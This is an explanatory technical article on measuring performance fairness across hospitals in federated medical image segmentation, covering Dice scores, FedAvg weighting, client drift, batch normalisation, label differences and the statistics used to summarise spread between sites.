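# Performance fairness across sites in federated medical image segmentation, and how it is measured

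## Training one segmentation model across hospitals, and what fairness between sites means

Federated medical image segmentation lets several hospitals train one image-outlining model together while each keeps its scans on its own computers. Performance fairness across sites means that the finished model works about equally well at every participating hospital, which is often not the case. Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, used the standard training method on retinal photographs from six sources. The shared model scored between 81 and 91 out of 100 on five of them and 41 on the other. The average score of 78 does not show that the model fails at one site. Most papers measure this unevenness by the standard deviation of the sites' scores.

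### Segmentation and the Dice score

Segmenting a medical image means marking which pixels belong to a structure, such as the prostate on an MRI slice, a tumour in a brain scan, or a polyp in a frame of endoscopy video. Doctors use the outlines to measure structures and plan treatment. For instance, a surgeon choosing the size of a hip implant needs to know exactly where the bone ends. Segmentation models are neural networks, most often U-Nets, that output the probability that each pixel belongs to the structure. They learn from images on which an expert has outlined the structure, and researchers then test them on similar images left out of training.

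The usual test score is the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels that the model marks and B the set that the expert marked, then

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

Suppose the model and the expert each mark 100 pixels, and 80 of these are the same. Dice is then 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.80, which many papers write as 80%. The model missed 20 pixels that the expert marked and marked 20 that the expert did not. On a 256 by 256 image, that is 40 errors in 65,536 pixels, so pixel accuracy would be 99.9%, because almost all of the image is background. Dice does not count the background pixels that both leave unmarked.

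Dice penalises the same error more heavily on small structures. The same 40 wrong pixels around an organ of 1,000 pixels give a Dice of 0.98. The score also breaks down on images with nothing to outline, where a single stray pixel brings it to zero. *MedFL-Stress* (Naseer, Azhar and Butt, 2026), a robustness test on brain tumours, left out every slice without a tumour, so its scores measure how well a model outlines tumours but not whether it raises false alarms on healthy tissue. Some papers instead report intersection over union, which divides the shared pixels by all the pixels marked in either outline. In the example, the same pair of outlines scores 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, so the two measures should never be reported in the same column.

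### One round of FedAvg

The simplest way to get one model from many hospitals is pooled training: copy all the scans to one place and train there. Privacy law (HIPAA in the United States, GDPR in Europe) and the hospitals' own rules often stand in the way. Federated learning moves the model around and leaves the scans where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google with phones in mind, for tasks such as predicting the next word that a user will type. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, remains the baseline in nearly every later comparison. With hospitals in place of phones, one round goes like this:

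1. A central server sends the current model to every site. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w.
2. Each site k trains its copy on its own images. It takes a small batch b, computes how wrong the model is on that batch (the loss, ℓ), and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss: wₖ ← wₖ − η∇ℓ(wₖ; b), where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this until it has gone through its images once, or several times.
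3. Each site sends its changed parameters wₖ back. The images stay.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of training images nₖ out of the total n:

w ← Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) × wₖ

The server sends the result back to the hospitals as the starting point for the next round. In *FedCLAM*, Siomos, Passerat-Palmbach and Tarroni (2025) ran 200 rounds for retinal images and 500 for prostate images, and each site made one pass through its local data per round. When federated learning is used on phones, the server picks a random fraction of the devices each round. Hospitals are few, so normally all of them take part.

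The whole procedure is an attempt to find the parameters that minimise

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) × Fₖ(w)

where Fₖ(w) is the average loss on site k's images. Multiply the average at a site by the number of images there and the site disappears from the formula: f is just the average loss over all images, wherever they happen to be. Each site's influence is therefore its share of the images. The four retinal sources that Siomos and colleagues used hold 400, 400, 159 and 101 images, which under this rule gives the largest two a weight of 38% each and the smallest about 10%.

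A site's weight also depends on whether its data are counted in image slices or patients. *FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 federated methods on nine segmentation tasks, lists one prostate site with 468 slices from 19 patients and another with 411 slices from 30 patients. The first site gets 25% of the weight in that six-site collection and the second gets 22% when slices are counted, but they would get 16% and 26% if patients were counted instead.

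McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can, in general, produce an arbitrarily bad model. They trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and then mixed their parameters. The mixture was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, an equal-weight average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every site starts from the same model in step 1. However, both sets of digits were random draws from one source. Scans from different hospitals are not, and local models trained on them can diverge between averaging steps.

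No term in the objective prevents performance from falling at an individual site. If a parameter change helps a site with 400 images and hurts one with 101, the average can still improve, and FedAvg will tend to make the change.

### Performance fairness

*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) starts from that gap in the objective, and later segmentation papers adopted its definition of fairness. Under this definition, which Li and colleagues called informal, the fairer of two trained models is the one whose performance is more uniform across participants. They measured performance as the model's accuracy on each participant's own test data and uniformity mainly by variance, but noted that there are many other ways to measure uniformity.

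The definition compares models but sets no threshold above which a model counts as fair. Li and colleagues wanted accuracy to be more uniform across participants at about the same average. They thought requiring identical accuracy made no sense when the participants' data vary so much. The definition itself omits the condition about the average, so a model can count as fairer even if it is worse at every hospital. For example, a model that scores 70 at each of four hospitals is "fairer" than one that scores 90, 90, 90 and 75.

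The definition also comes from work outside medicine. Li and colleagues wrote for networks of "hundreds to millions" of devices and tested their method on groups ranging from 23 vehicle sensors to 1,101 Twitter accounts. Jiang and colleagues then applied the same idea to six prostate sites and six retinal sites, and Siomos and colleagues applied it to six prostate sites and four retinal sites. The tasks in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark have between two and nine sites.

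Some fairness measures designed for large numbers of devices do not work for a small group of hospitals. Li and colleagues could report the average accuracy of the worst tenth of devices, but a tenth of six hospitals is less than one hospital. A phone or an account also usually represents one person, whereas a hospital's score is an average over its patients. Hospitals can therefore have similar scores even when results vary considerably among the patients within each one.

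### Fairness between patient groups, and fair reward

A model can perform equally well at every hospital and still be worse for one group of patients. If its Dice is 0.90 on men and 0.80 on women, two hospitals where half the patients are women will both score 0.85, so the spread between sites is zero. Fairness between demographic groups is about gaps like the one between men and women here. In *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026) studied such gaps on hip and knee X-rays, comparing results for Black and white patients and for men and women. They also trained across several simulated sites, but they measured fairness between the patient groups. The two kinds of fairness overlap only when sites and groups coincide, as when one hospital serves most of the patients of one group.

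Collaboration fairness means that each site is rewarded in proportion to what it contributes. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a free rider, a hospital with too little data that copies one image many times, joins the training and receives the shared model. FedAvg would give this hospital extra weight because it weights sites by their number of images. In their experiments, they made each site the free rider in turn and could identify it within ten rounds from the direction of its updates and the errors on its data. Under collaboration fairness, such a site deserves little. If the reward is a better model, this can conflict directly with performance fairness, under which a low score at the free rider's hospital is a gap like any other and closing it makes the model fairer.

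Researchers use the term "client-level fairness" to mean different things. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, list seven notions of fairness in federated learning. They use "client-level fairness" for equal access to the training and "performance distribution fairness" for even accuracy. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, use "client-level fairness" for even accuracy.

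Mir and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of federated learning in healthcare from 2020 to 2024. Half of them, 19, dealt with fairness between sites, and 22 dealt with fairness between demographic groups; a study could count under both. The share dealing with fairness between sites is certainly too high for the field as a whole, because the search accepted only papers that mentioned ethics, fairness, privacy or something similar. (The review gives two totals for the papers read in full, 268 and 302, but only 268 fits its other figures.) A paper can also address fairness between sites without making it a priority. Naseer and colleagues, reviewing the literature on federated medical imaging, almost never found the worst hospital's score reported as a main result.

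### The test collections, and which "sites" are hospitals

Studies in this area reuse a handful of public image collections, in which "site" can mean a hospital, a scanner or a downloaded dataset. When each site is a hospital, a low score points to a hospital whose patients would get worse outlines. Scores for scanners or datasets still show how well the model segments different images, but they don't correspond to particular hospitals.

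The prostate MRI collection is the most solid in this respect. Liu, Dou and Heng (2020) assembled it for a different purpose in *Shape-aware Meta-learning for Generalizing Prostate MRI Segmentation to Unseen Domains*, which trains a model on some hospitals and tests it on one it has never seen. They combined three public datasets and split two of them by origin, because those two mixed scans from several places. The collection covers six real institutions in Europe and the United States, with 30, 30, 19, 13, 12 and 12 patients. The scanners come from three manufacturers and have different field strengths, and three of the hospitals used a receiver coil placed in the rectum, which changes how the prostate looks. The collection is small. Zhu and colleagues keep a fifth of each hospital's patients for testing, which is two or three people at the two smallest sites.

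Retinal fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, are used to outline the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the cup inside it. The sites in this task correspond less closely to hospitals. *HCDG* (2021), a paper on models for unseen hospitals, traces the four-source version to three public datasets, so one dataset must supply two of the "sites". One source is the Aravind eye hospital, with 101 images. Another is the validation set of REFUGE, a public competition, with 400 images listed as coming from a Canon CR-2 camera. The six-source version that Jiang and colleagues used draws on four published collections. Two papers that both report "retinal fundus" results may therefore have tested on different sites, so their spreads across sites are not comparable. Zhu and colleagues use a third retinal task, outlining blood vessels, in which each of the six sites is a public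 dataset of 22 to 49 images, and one of those datasets already mixes images from three cameras.

Zhu and colleagues treat five public datasets of endoscopy images as five sites for polyp segmentation, and name a hospital for only one. The datasets range from 60 to 612 images. In their pathology task, the three sites are three slide scanners with 60 images each.

Brain tumour MRI datasets for this research have either real or simulated sites. The 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge (FeTS2022) collected real data from 1,251 patients, and Zhu and colleagues used the nine largest contributors, which they describe as institutions but do not name. Three of these sites have 170, 170 and 171 patients, and another three have 127, 127 and 128. Nine independent hospitals are unlikely to have such similar numbers of patients; more likely, someone split two large institutions into thirds. *MedFL-Stress*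 uses simulated sites. Naseer and colleagues divided 314 cases from an earlier brain tumour dataset, BraTS 2020, into four nearly equal parts to represent four hospitals. They left one part unchanged and altered the contrast, brightness or sharpness of the others by computer, so they know exactly how the images differ between sites, which nobody can know for the real collections.

| Collection | Structure outlined | Sites | What a site is |
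|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI (Liu and colleagues) | Prostate | 6 | A hospital |
| Retinal fundus, four sources (Siomos and colleagues) | Optic disc and cup | 4 | A public dataset or part of one |
| Retinal fundus, six sources (Jiang and colleagues) | Optic disc and cup | 6 | A source within four published collections |
| Polyp endoscopy (Zhu and colleagues) | Polyps | 5 | A public dataset |
| FeTS2022 brain MRI (Zhu and colleagues) | Brain tumour | 9 | An unnamed institution, in some cases probably a third of one |
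| BraTS 2020 brain MRI (Naseer and colleagues) | Brain tumour | 4 | A quarter of one dataset, three of the four altered by computer |

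## Why a shared model works better at some sites than at others

A shared model can do badly at a hospital because that hospital's images are unusual or hard to outline, or because of how federated training combines the sites' models. Training a single model on all the sites' pooled scans helps to separate these causes. If that model also does worse at one hospital than at the others, averaging cannot be the reason for the gap. Any increase in the gap under FedAvg comes from the federated procedure.

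### Appearance shift

Two MRI scanners can show the same tumour with different contrast, brightness, noise and sharpness. A segmentation network finds edges with filters learned from its training images. If tumours stand out clearly at most sites but only faintly at one, a filter that works at the others may miss the edge there. Most researchers rescale every scan to the same mean and standard deviation before training, which removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, but not blur, noise or contrast changes that affect dark and bright tissue differently.

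Naseer and colleagues built *MedFL-Stress* to isolate the effect of differences in image appearance. Its four simulated hospitals have nearly equal amounts of data, so dataset size cannot explain a performance gap between them. Another 55 cases are used for testing. The researchers left the first hospital's images unchanged and altered the second's contrast by raising each intensity to the power 1.5. They multiplied the third's intensities by 0.8 and added 0.1, and they added noise to the fourth's images and then blurred them. They defined four levels of severity, from no change up to these settings, but report results only for the strongest.

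The gap between the best and worst sites was 0.055 with pooled training and 0.085 under FedAvg, so about two thirds of the FedAvg gap was present without federation. The rest came almost entirely from the weakest site, which fell from 0.622 to 0.592, while the best site went from 0.678 to 0.676. The average over the four sites dropped by only 0.019.

Naseer and colleagues then reran FedAvg and three other federated methods (q-FedAvg, FedProx and FedBN) with five random seeds each, using 200 random slices per site in each round. The gap between the best and worst scores averaged 0.087 for FedAvg, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.010. The gap was also positive in every run, but this is less informative because it can never be negative.

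The split between 0.055 and 0.030 is much less certain. It comes from one pooled model and one FedAvg model, each trained with a single seed on 2D slices instead of whole scans. The experiment has no result for unaltered images, so the size of the gap without any shift is unknown. The simulated shift is also not always realistic. Naseer and colleagues altered the scans after rescaling them, but a real hospital would rescale whatever its scanner produced, which would completely undo the third site's change. They also trained no model on one site's data alone, so the experiment does not show whether the weakest site gained or lost by taking part.

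Real differences in scan appearance do not always follow hospital boundaries either. Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien (2023), in *Whole-brain radiomics for clustered federated personalization in brain tumor segmentation*, computed 372 measures of intensity and texture for each patient in FeTS2022. They found two visibly different kinds of scan at one institution, so a single score for that institution averages over both.

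### Cases that are harder to outline

Some hospitals see patients whose lesions are hard to outline on any scanner. Small lesions are a clear example, because a few wrong pixels lower the Dice score more on a small structure. Schutte, Corbetta and colleagues (2024), in *FedGS*, point out that lesion sizes differ between centres. A specialised cancer institute, for example, may have few small, early tumours. In the six-centre polyp collection they used, small polyps were a minority at every centre. A model that minimises the average loss therefore learns mostly from larger polyps, and a centre with many small ones will tend to score lower.

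In *Federative ischemic stroke segmentation as alternative to overcome domain-shift multi-institution challenges* (2025), FedAvg performed slightly worse than pooled training on strokes of 5 ml or less. The paper suggests that the averaging weights may contribute, because they depend on the number of patients and not on what the scans contain.

The best evidence on hard cases comes from the original version of FeTS2022, which has 23 real institutions. Four of them contributed only low-grade gliomas, slower-growing brain tumours that show up less clearly after an injection of contrast agent. Manthe and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a score for every institution:

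| Institution | Test patients | Pooled training | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 77 | 0.930 | 0.926 |
| 12 (low-grade only) | 2 | 0.739 | 0.703 |
| 13 (low-grade only) | 6 | 0.625 | 0.491 |
| 14 (low-grade only) | 1 | 0.626 | 0.612 |
| 15 (low-grade only) | 2 | 0.592 | 0.528 |

One or two test patients are weak evidence, but the same team later found the same pattern in a larger benchmark that used every patient as a test case once (Manthe, Duffner and Lartizien, 2024, *Federated brain tumor segmentation*). The pooled model did worse at these four institutions and at a fifth, and FedAvg did significantly worse than the pooled model at all five.

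The 2024 benchmark partly tests whether low-grade tumours are hard to segment or just rare. The team dropped every patient whose tumour grade was unknown and cut the largest institution to 35 patients, which raised the low-grade share to about 30%. The same five institutions still scored lowest, even with pooled training. Rarity is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although low-grade tumours were still outnumbered. The Dice score may also account for some of the difference. One of the three regions it covers is the part of the tumour that takes up contrast agent. This part is often small in low-grade tumours, and when it is absent, the score for that region can only be 0 or 1.

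In both brain tumour studies, most of the gap between the best and worst sites existed before federation, but this is not true of every task. In *When to Adapt?*, Shiranthika and Saeedi (2026) trained pooled and federated models on three more segmentation tasks, each with four public datasets as sites. The gaps below for these tasks, and for the 23 institutions, are calculated from the published site scores.

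| Task | Gap, pooled training | Gap, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, simulated shift (Naseer and colleagues) | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| Brain tumour, 23 institutions (Manthe and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Skin lesions (Shiranthika and Saeedi) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Breast tumours (Shiranthika and Saeedi) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Colon polyps (Shiranthika and Saeedi) | 0.12 | 0.38 |

For polyps, federation caused most of the gap. The score on one dataset, ETIS-Larib, fell from 0.79 with pooled training to 0.44 under FedAvg. These results need some caution because the same table lists a perfect Dice of 1.0000 for another method at three of the four polyp sites, which is hardly possible with real outlines. But Zhu and colleagues also used ETIS-Larib as a site, and its FedAvg score of 49.68 out of 100 was the lowest of their five polyp datasets. Shiranthika and Saeedi attribute the differences between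 polyp datasets mainly to structure, such as polyp shape and camera position, and the differences between skin datasets mainly to appearance.

### Weighting by data size

FedAvg weights sites by their number of images, so small sites have little influence on the shared model. The six prostate sites in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark have a total of 1,856 images. The smallest, HK, has 157, which gives it 8% of the weight.

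| Site | Images | Aggregation weight | Approximate influence | Dice under FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2CVB | 468 | 25% | 33% | 87.06 |
| RUNMC | 411 | 22% | 26% | 76.35 |
| BMC | 384 | 21% | 22% | 86.29 |
| BIDMC | 261 | 14% | 10% | 88.99 |
| UCL | 175 | 9% | 5% | 87.15 |
| HK | 157 | 8% | 4% | 78.48 |

The "approximate influence" column is more lopsided than the weights because FedAvg, in its usual form, counts size twice. Each site goes through all its images in every round, in batches of a fixed size B. A site with twice as many images therefore takes twice as many steps, and its model moves about twice as far. The server then gives that longer move twice the weight. If gₖ is the average gradient at site k, and it changes little during the round, then

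change in shared model ≈ −(η ÷ B) × Σₖ (nₖ² ÷ n) × gₖ

Influence grows with the square of the number of images, and the smallest prostate site drops from 8% to about 4%.

In the original FeTS2022 data, two institutions hold 71% of the patients. (Six of the nine sites in Zhu and colleagues' version hold the same share in total, which supports the suspicion that they are these two institutions, each split into three.) Manthe and colleagues tried to reduce the double counting in two ways. Giving every institution the same weight lowered the average Dice from 0.891 to 0.871, and having every institution take the same number of steps lowered it to 0.889. Both changes reduced the loss at institution 13, the low-grade site with the most test patients. The large institutions were therefore worsening results at the unusual ones, but they were also helping the shared model learn quickly. When Manthe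 and colleagues shuffled the training scans and divided them evenly among 23 artificial sites, so that the sites had similar data, the average still fell to 0.878, although the low-grade institutions did slightly better.

But size does not determine which site scores worst. RUNMC has the lowest prostate score under FedAvg, 76.35, despite having the second-largest weight. UCL has less than half as many images and scores 87.15. RUNMC's score varied by about 2.4 points over three training runs and HK's by 3.5, so either could be the lowest. Both score well below the other four sites, although RUNMC is large and HK is small. A model trained on RUNMC's data alone scored 76.37, so giving RUNMC more weight in the average would probably not have raised its score much.

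Small sites can also score well on other tasks in the benchmark. The smallest polyp dataset, with 60 images, has the highest FedAvg score of the five (89.99). For the pancreas, the smallest site has 17 scans and scores 71.35, while the largest has 162 and scores 54.71. A small site whose images resemble those at the other sites loses little from its low weight, because training on their images also improves the model's performance on its own.

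### Client drift

Between rounds of averaging, each site trains only on its own images, so its model moves towards whatever suits those images, which is called client drift. If every site took just one training step on all its data before averaging, the result would be the same as one step on the pooled data, but this is no longer true when sites take more steps.

A model with a single parameter w shows why. Suppose that site A's loss is w², site B's is 9(w − 1)², and both have equal weight. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.9, close to B's ideal value of 1, because B's loss rises more steeply. But if each site trains until it reaches its own minimum, A sends back 0, B sends back 1, and the server averages them to 0.5 in every round.

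| | A's loss | B's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared value, w = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| After drift, w = 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Drift nearly triples the average loss by raising B's loss, even though A's loss falls. The server cannot detect this from the parameters alone because they do not show how steeply each site's loss changes with them.

Manthe and colleagues' benchmark gives some evidence that drift hurts unusual hospitals. They tested SCAFFOLD, which corrects each local step by an estimate of how the site's gradient differs from the average. It raised the average Dice from 0.891 to 0.897 and helped most of the low-grade institutions, with the clearest gain at institution 13. However, it did not beat FedAvg in the reduced dataset with more low-grade patients.

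More local training does not reliably lower scores, even though it should increase drift. Zhu and colleagues kept the total at 400 passes through the data on six tasks and varied how often the server averaged, from after every pass to after every eighth. With less frequent averaging, FedAvg did better on the prostate and breast ultrasound tasks and worse on images of the eyelid's oil glands. On polyps, it first improved and then declined. They plotted only one score per task, which could hide opposite effects at different sites.

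### Batch normalisation

Many segmentation networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values passing through the network in a steady range. For each feature, the layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch of images, replaces each value x by (x − μ) ÷ σ, and then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time there may be only one image, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ² from training. Under FedAvg, the server averages these statistics over the sites along with the rest of the model.

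Averaging batch normalisation statistics across sites works poorly when the sites' images differ. Suppose a feature has mean 0 at site A and mean 4 at site B, with variance 1 at both, and A has 90% of the images. During training, each site subtracts its own mean, so later layers always receive values centred on 0. At test time, the model instead subtracts the server's weighted average of the two means, which is 0.4. A's values are then centred on −0.4, close to 0, but B's are centred on 3.6, far from what the later layers received in training. The averaged variance is also too low. It is 1, but the variance over all the images is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 2.44, because averaging the two variances leaves out the distance between the means. *Hybrid Batch Normalisation* (2025) makes the general point that averaged local statistics only approximate the global ones the model needs at test time.

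Using the correct statistics at test time would solve only part of the problem. During training, a batch normalization layer's output and gradient for one image also depend on the other images in the batch. *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (2023) found that both the statistics and the related gradients must match across sites. *FedBN* (2021) leaves each site with its own batch normalization layers instead of averaging them.

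Zhu and colleagues' results include a fairly direct test using SioBN, a variant that averages the network's weights but keeps the normalisation statistics at each site. It raised the score for DRIVE, one of the retinal vessel datasets, from 70.43 to 75.70. But at the largest prostate site the score fell from 87.06 to 83.24, with large variation between runs.

Sites can also fall behind when the model doesn't use batch normalisation. In both papers, Manthe and colleagues used instance normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from each image separately, so the server has no such statistics to average. The low-grade institutions still did worse under FedAvg than with pooled training.

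### Differences in the labels

Hospitals can also differ in how their experts draw outlines. One radiologist may include the blurred rim of a tumour while another leaves it out. Suppose an organ is a circle with a radius of 20 pixels, and the experts at one hospital always draw it with a radius of 21. A model that perfectly reproduces the narrower outline gets a Dice score of 2 × 20² ÷ (20² + 21²) = 0.95 against the wider one. For a lesion with a radius of 5 pixels, the same one-pixel difference lowers the score to 0.82. A gap between sites can therefore come partly from different conventions in the test labels, even when neither hospital's outlines are wrong.

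Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, studied imperfect training labels on six datasets. Five datasets have outlines by several people, so the researchers could train on one person's outline, picked at random for each image, and test against a consensus of all the outlines. For the sixth, they trained on computer-generated outlines and tested against an expert's. They compared four arrangements: clean labels at every site, noisy labels at every site, noisy labels for half the images at every site, and only noisy labels at some sites with only clean labels at the others.

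Averaged over the six datasets, FedAvg scored 70.6 with clean labels and 65.8 with noisy ones. Noise in half the images at every site lowered the score by only about one point, to 69.6, while noise concentrated at some sites lowered it by three, to 67.6. However, the amount of noise also differed, since the concentrated arrangement affected between 29% and 74% of the images, depending on the dataset, and the even one affected about 50%.

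Three of the datasets allow a fairer comparison, because there the concentrated arrangement had no more noise than the even one:

| Dataset | Noisy images, spread evenly | Dice | Noisy images, concentrated | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50% | 56.7 | 29% | 52.6 |
| Mouse tumours, micro-CT | 50% | 92.7 | 33% | 91.0 |
| Multi-rater MRI | 49% | 80.5 | 48% | 77.4 |

Concentrated noise did more harm in all three. A likely reason is that a site with mixed labels still has good ones to learn from, while a site with only poor labels trains on nothing else before sending its model to the server. Bujotzek and colleagues report averages over the sites, so their results do not show whether performance fell more at the poorly labelled hospitals or the well-labelled ones.

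Missing labels can do much more damage than imprecise ones. Suppose one hospital has outlined only the left lung on its chest X-rays and another only the right. Ordinary training treats everything without an outline as background, so the second hospital's images train the model to label left lungs as background. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this situation in *Conditional Distillation for Federated Learning with Partially Labeled Data*, using four public X-ray datasets as sites, each supplying labels for one structure. Only the Montgomery site supplied left-lung outlines for training, but the researchers had left-lung outlines from other sites for testing.

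The shared FedAvg model scored 0.973 on left lungs at Montgomery but 0.524 at Shenzhen, which had supplied only right-lung outlines. On right lungs it scored 0.964 at Shenzhen and 0.669 at Montgomery. These gaps appeared even though Wang and colleagues had already changed the loss so that it did not penalise the model for marking structures a site had not labelled. They attribute such failures partly to forgetting: a site without left-lung outlines trains the model for 500 steps per round with nothing to maintain its ability to find left lungs. Since the same model still did well at Montgomery, it may also have learned to mark left lungs only in images that resemble Montgomery's.

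Appearance shift alone cannot explain the low score at Shenzhen, because a model trained without federation scored 0.957 there even though its only left-lung outlines came from Montgomery.

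## Standard deviation, worst-site score and other measures of spread

When researchers compare two training methods, each method usually scores higher at some sites and lower at others. To decide which method's scores are more even across sites, they summarize each set of scores with a single statistic, and the choice of statistic can change the answer.

The retinal model that Jiang and colleagues trained with FedAvg is a good test case because it clearly fails at one site. Its scores at the six sites were 81.34, 85.21, 83.28, 88.16, 40.81 and 90.79. In the table, aₖ is the score at site k, and n is the number of sites (in the FedAvg formulas, n is the number of images). For the entropy, pₖ is site k's share of the total score, aₖ ÷ Σaₖ.

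| Measure | Formula | What improves it | Retinal model | Value if all sites are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted mean | ā = Σaₖ ÷ n | A gain at any site | 78.27 | Any |
| Worst-site score | min aₖ | A gain at the worst site | 40.81 | Any |
| Best–worst gap | max aₖ − min aₖ | A gain at the worst site or a loss at the best | 49.98 | 0 |
| Variance | s² = Σ(aₖ − ā)² ÷ n | Scores moving towards the mean from either side | 290.1 | 0 |
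| Standard deviation | s = √s² | As for variance | 17.03 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity to the all-ones vector | Σaₖ ÷ √(n × Σaₖ²) | A smaller s relative to ā | 0.977 | 1 |
| Jain's index | (Σaₖ)² ÷ (n × Σaₖ²) | A smaller s relative to ā | 0.955 | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | Site shares moving closer together | 1.764 | ln n = 1.792 |

### Mean, worst site and gap

The equally weighted mean counts every hospital once, whatever its size. Zhu and colleagues report it as "aDice", alongside the worst-site score ("wDice") and the standard deviation. The alternative is to average over all images or patients, which gives large hospitals more weight.

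Average accuracy over all test data and average accuracy over sites can move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues tested their fairness method on predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role treated as a separate device. The method raised average accuracy over all test data from 51.1% to 52.1%, but lowered average accuracy over roles from 61.4% to 60.0%. The second change is smaller than the variation between their runs, so it may be due to chance. Still, a claim that a method "maintains average accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which average was used.

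The worst-site score measures how well the lowest-scoring hospital does, not how much hospitals differ, so it rises even if every hospital improves by the same amount. Naseer and colleagues want every federated benchmark to report it. But it ignores all the other sites, so four hospitals at 70, 90, 90 and 90 get the same worst-site score as four hospitals at 70. The worst site may also differ between methods, so a higher minimum does not mean that every weak hospital gained. The score also does not account for how well the worst site could have done by training alone.

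The best–worst gap depends only on the highest and lowest site scores. With two sites, as in Zhu and colleagues' task of outlining the eyelid's oil glands, it gives the same information as the standard deviation. With six, the standard deviation can be anywhere from 29% of the gap (when four sites are exactly halfway between the extremes) to 50% (when three sites are at each extreme). Adding a site can widen the gap but never narrow it if the other scores stay the same, so a gap across 23 institutions is not comparable with a gap across four.

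### Variance and standard deviation

The standard deviation uses every site's score, but squaring gives much more weight to scores far from the mean. With only six sites, one hospital often largely determines the result. The fifth retinal site scored 37.46 points below the mean, or 1,403 when squared. The squared distances for all six sites add up to 1,741, so this site accounts for 81% of the variance.

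The variance also treats deviations above and below the mean alike. If site k's score aₖ changes slightly, the variance across the n sites changes at a rate of 2(aₖ − ā) ÷ n, where ā is the mean score. This rate is positive for any site above the mean, so by this measure a small improvement at such a site makes the model less fair, and a small decline makes it fairer.

Variance and standard deviation always rank two models the same way, but percentage changes look larger in variance. Li and colleagues report that their method cut the variance by 45% on average. A 45% cut in variance is a 26% cut in standard deviation, because √0.55 ≈ 0.74. Variance is also in squared units, so switching scores from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies it by 10,000.

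### The near-duplicates

Li and colleagues also measured uniformity by cosine similarity and entropy. Cosine similarity treats the site scores as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between it and the vector (1, 1, …, 1), which represents equal scores. A little algebra shows how close this is to the standard deviation:

cosine similarity = 1 ÷ √(1 + (s ÷ ā)²)

Jain's index, which comes from research on sharing computer networks, is the square of this cosine. Both depend only on the coefficient of variation, s ÷ ā. *FEDEBA+* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also uses that ratio to capture fairness and accuracy in one number. The coefficient of variation, the cosine, the angle and Jain's index always put two models in the same order, so reporting several of them provides no more evidence than reporting one. On Li and colleagues' vehicle-sensor task, the variance was 291 and the mean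 over devices was 85.6, so the formula gives an angle of 11.3 degrees, which matches their table.

Entropy differs slightly but usually behaves the same way. It is highest when every site has an equal share of the total score, and for small differences between sites it is about half of (s ÷ ā)² below that maximum. Wang and colleagues conclude that variance, cosine similarity and entropy serve similar purposes and that one of them is enough. They chose variance because it is the most widely used.

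Variance and relative measures such as cosine similarity can disagree when the mean changes. If every hospital loses ten points, the standard deviation stays the same but the cosine similarity gets worse. If every score instead falls by a tenth of its value, the standard deviation also falls by a tenth, which counts as an improvement, while the cosine similarity stays the same.

The relative measures have two practical drawbacks for Dice scores. Their values cluster near 1, so even the retinal model, which is useless at one hospital in six, gets 0.955 on Jain's index. They also depend on whether the researcher uses scores or errors. For example, one pair of hospitals might score 98 and 96, and another pair 80 and 78. The first pair's scores are slightly more even in relative terms, but its errors (2 and 4) are much less even than the second pair's (20 and 22). The standard deviation is 1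 for both pairs, whether it is calculated from scores or errors.

### Dividing by n or by n − 1

The standard deviation has two common formulas. One divides the sum of squared distances by n, as in the table above, and the other divides by n − 1. The difference is negligible with thousands of phones but matters with a handful of hospitals.

Papers on federated segmentation use both, without saying which. Recomputing the spread from the published site scores shows that Jiang and colleagues and Siomos and colleagues divide by n − 1. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective to Boost Performance Fairness For Medical Federated Learning*, divide by n, and so do Zhu and colleagues in their benchmark. These are the results for FedAvg:

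| Source | Task | Published spread | Dividing by n | Dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Retina, 6 sites | 18.66 | 17.03 | 18.66 |
| Siomos and colleagues | Retina, 4 sites | 7.79 | 6.75 | 7.79 |
| Siomos and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 1.80 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| Yan and colleagues | Retina, 4 sites | 7.79 | 7.79 | 9.00 |
| Yan and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 4.54 | 4.55 | 4.98 |

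(The published 4.54 is probably 4.5498 cut off after two decimals.)

Two of the papers happen to report the same spread for FedAvg, 7.79, on retinal images from four sources, but they calculate it with different formulas. With the same formula for both, Yan and colleagues' model has a spread about 15% larger than the other model's.

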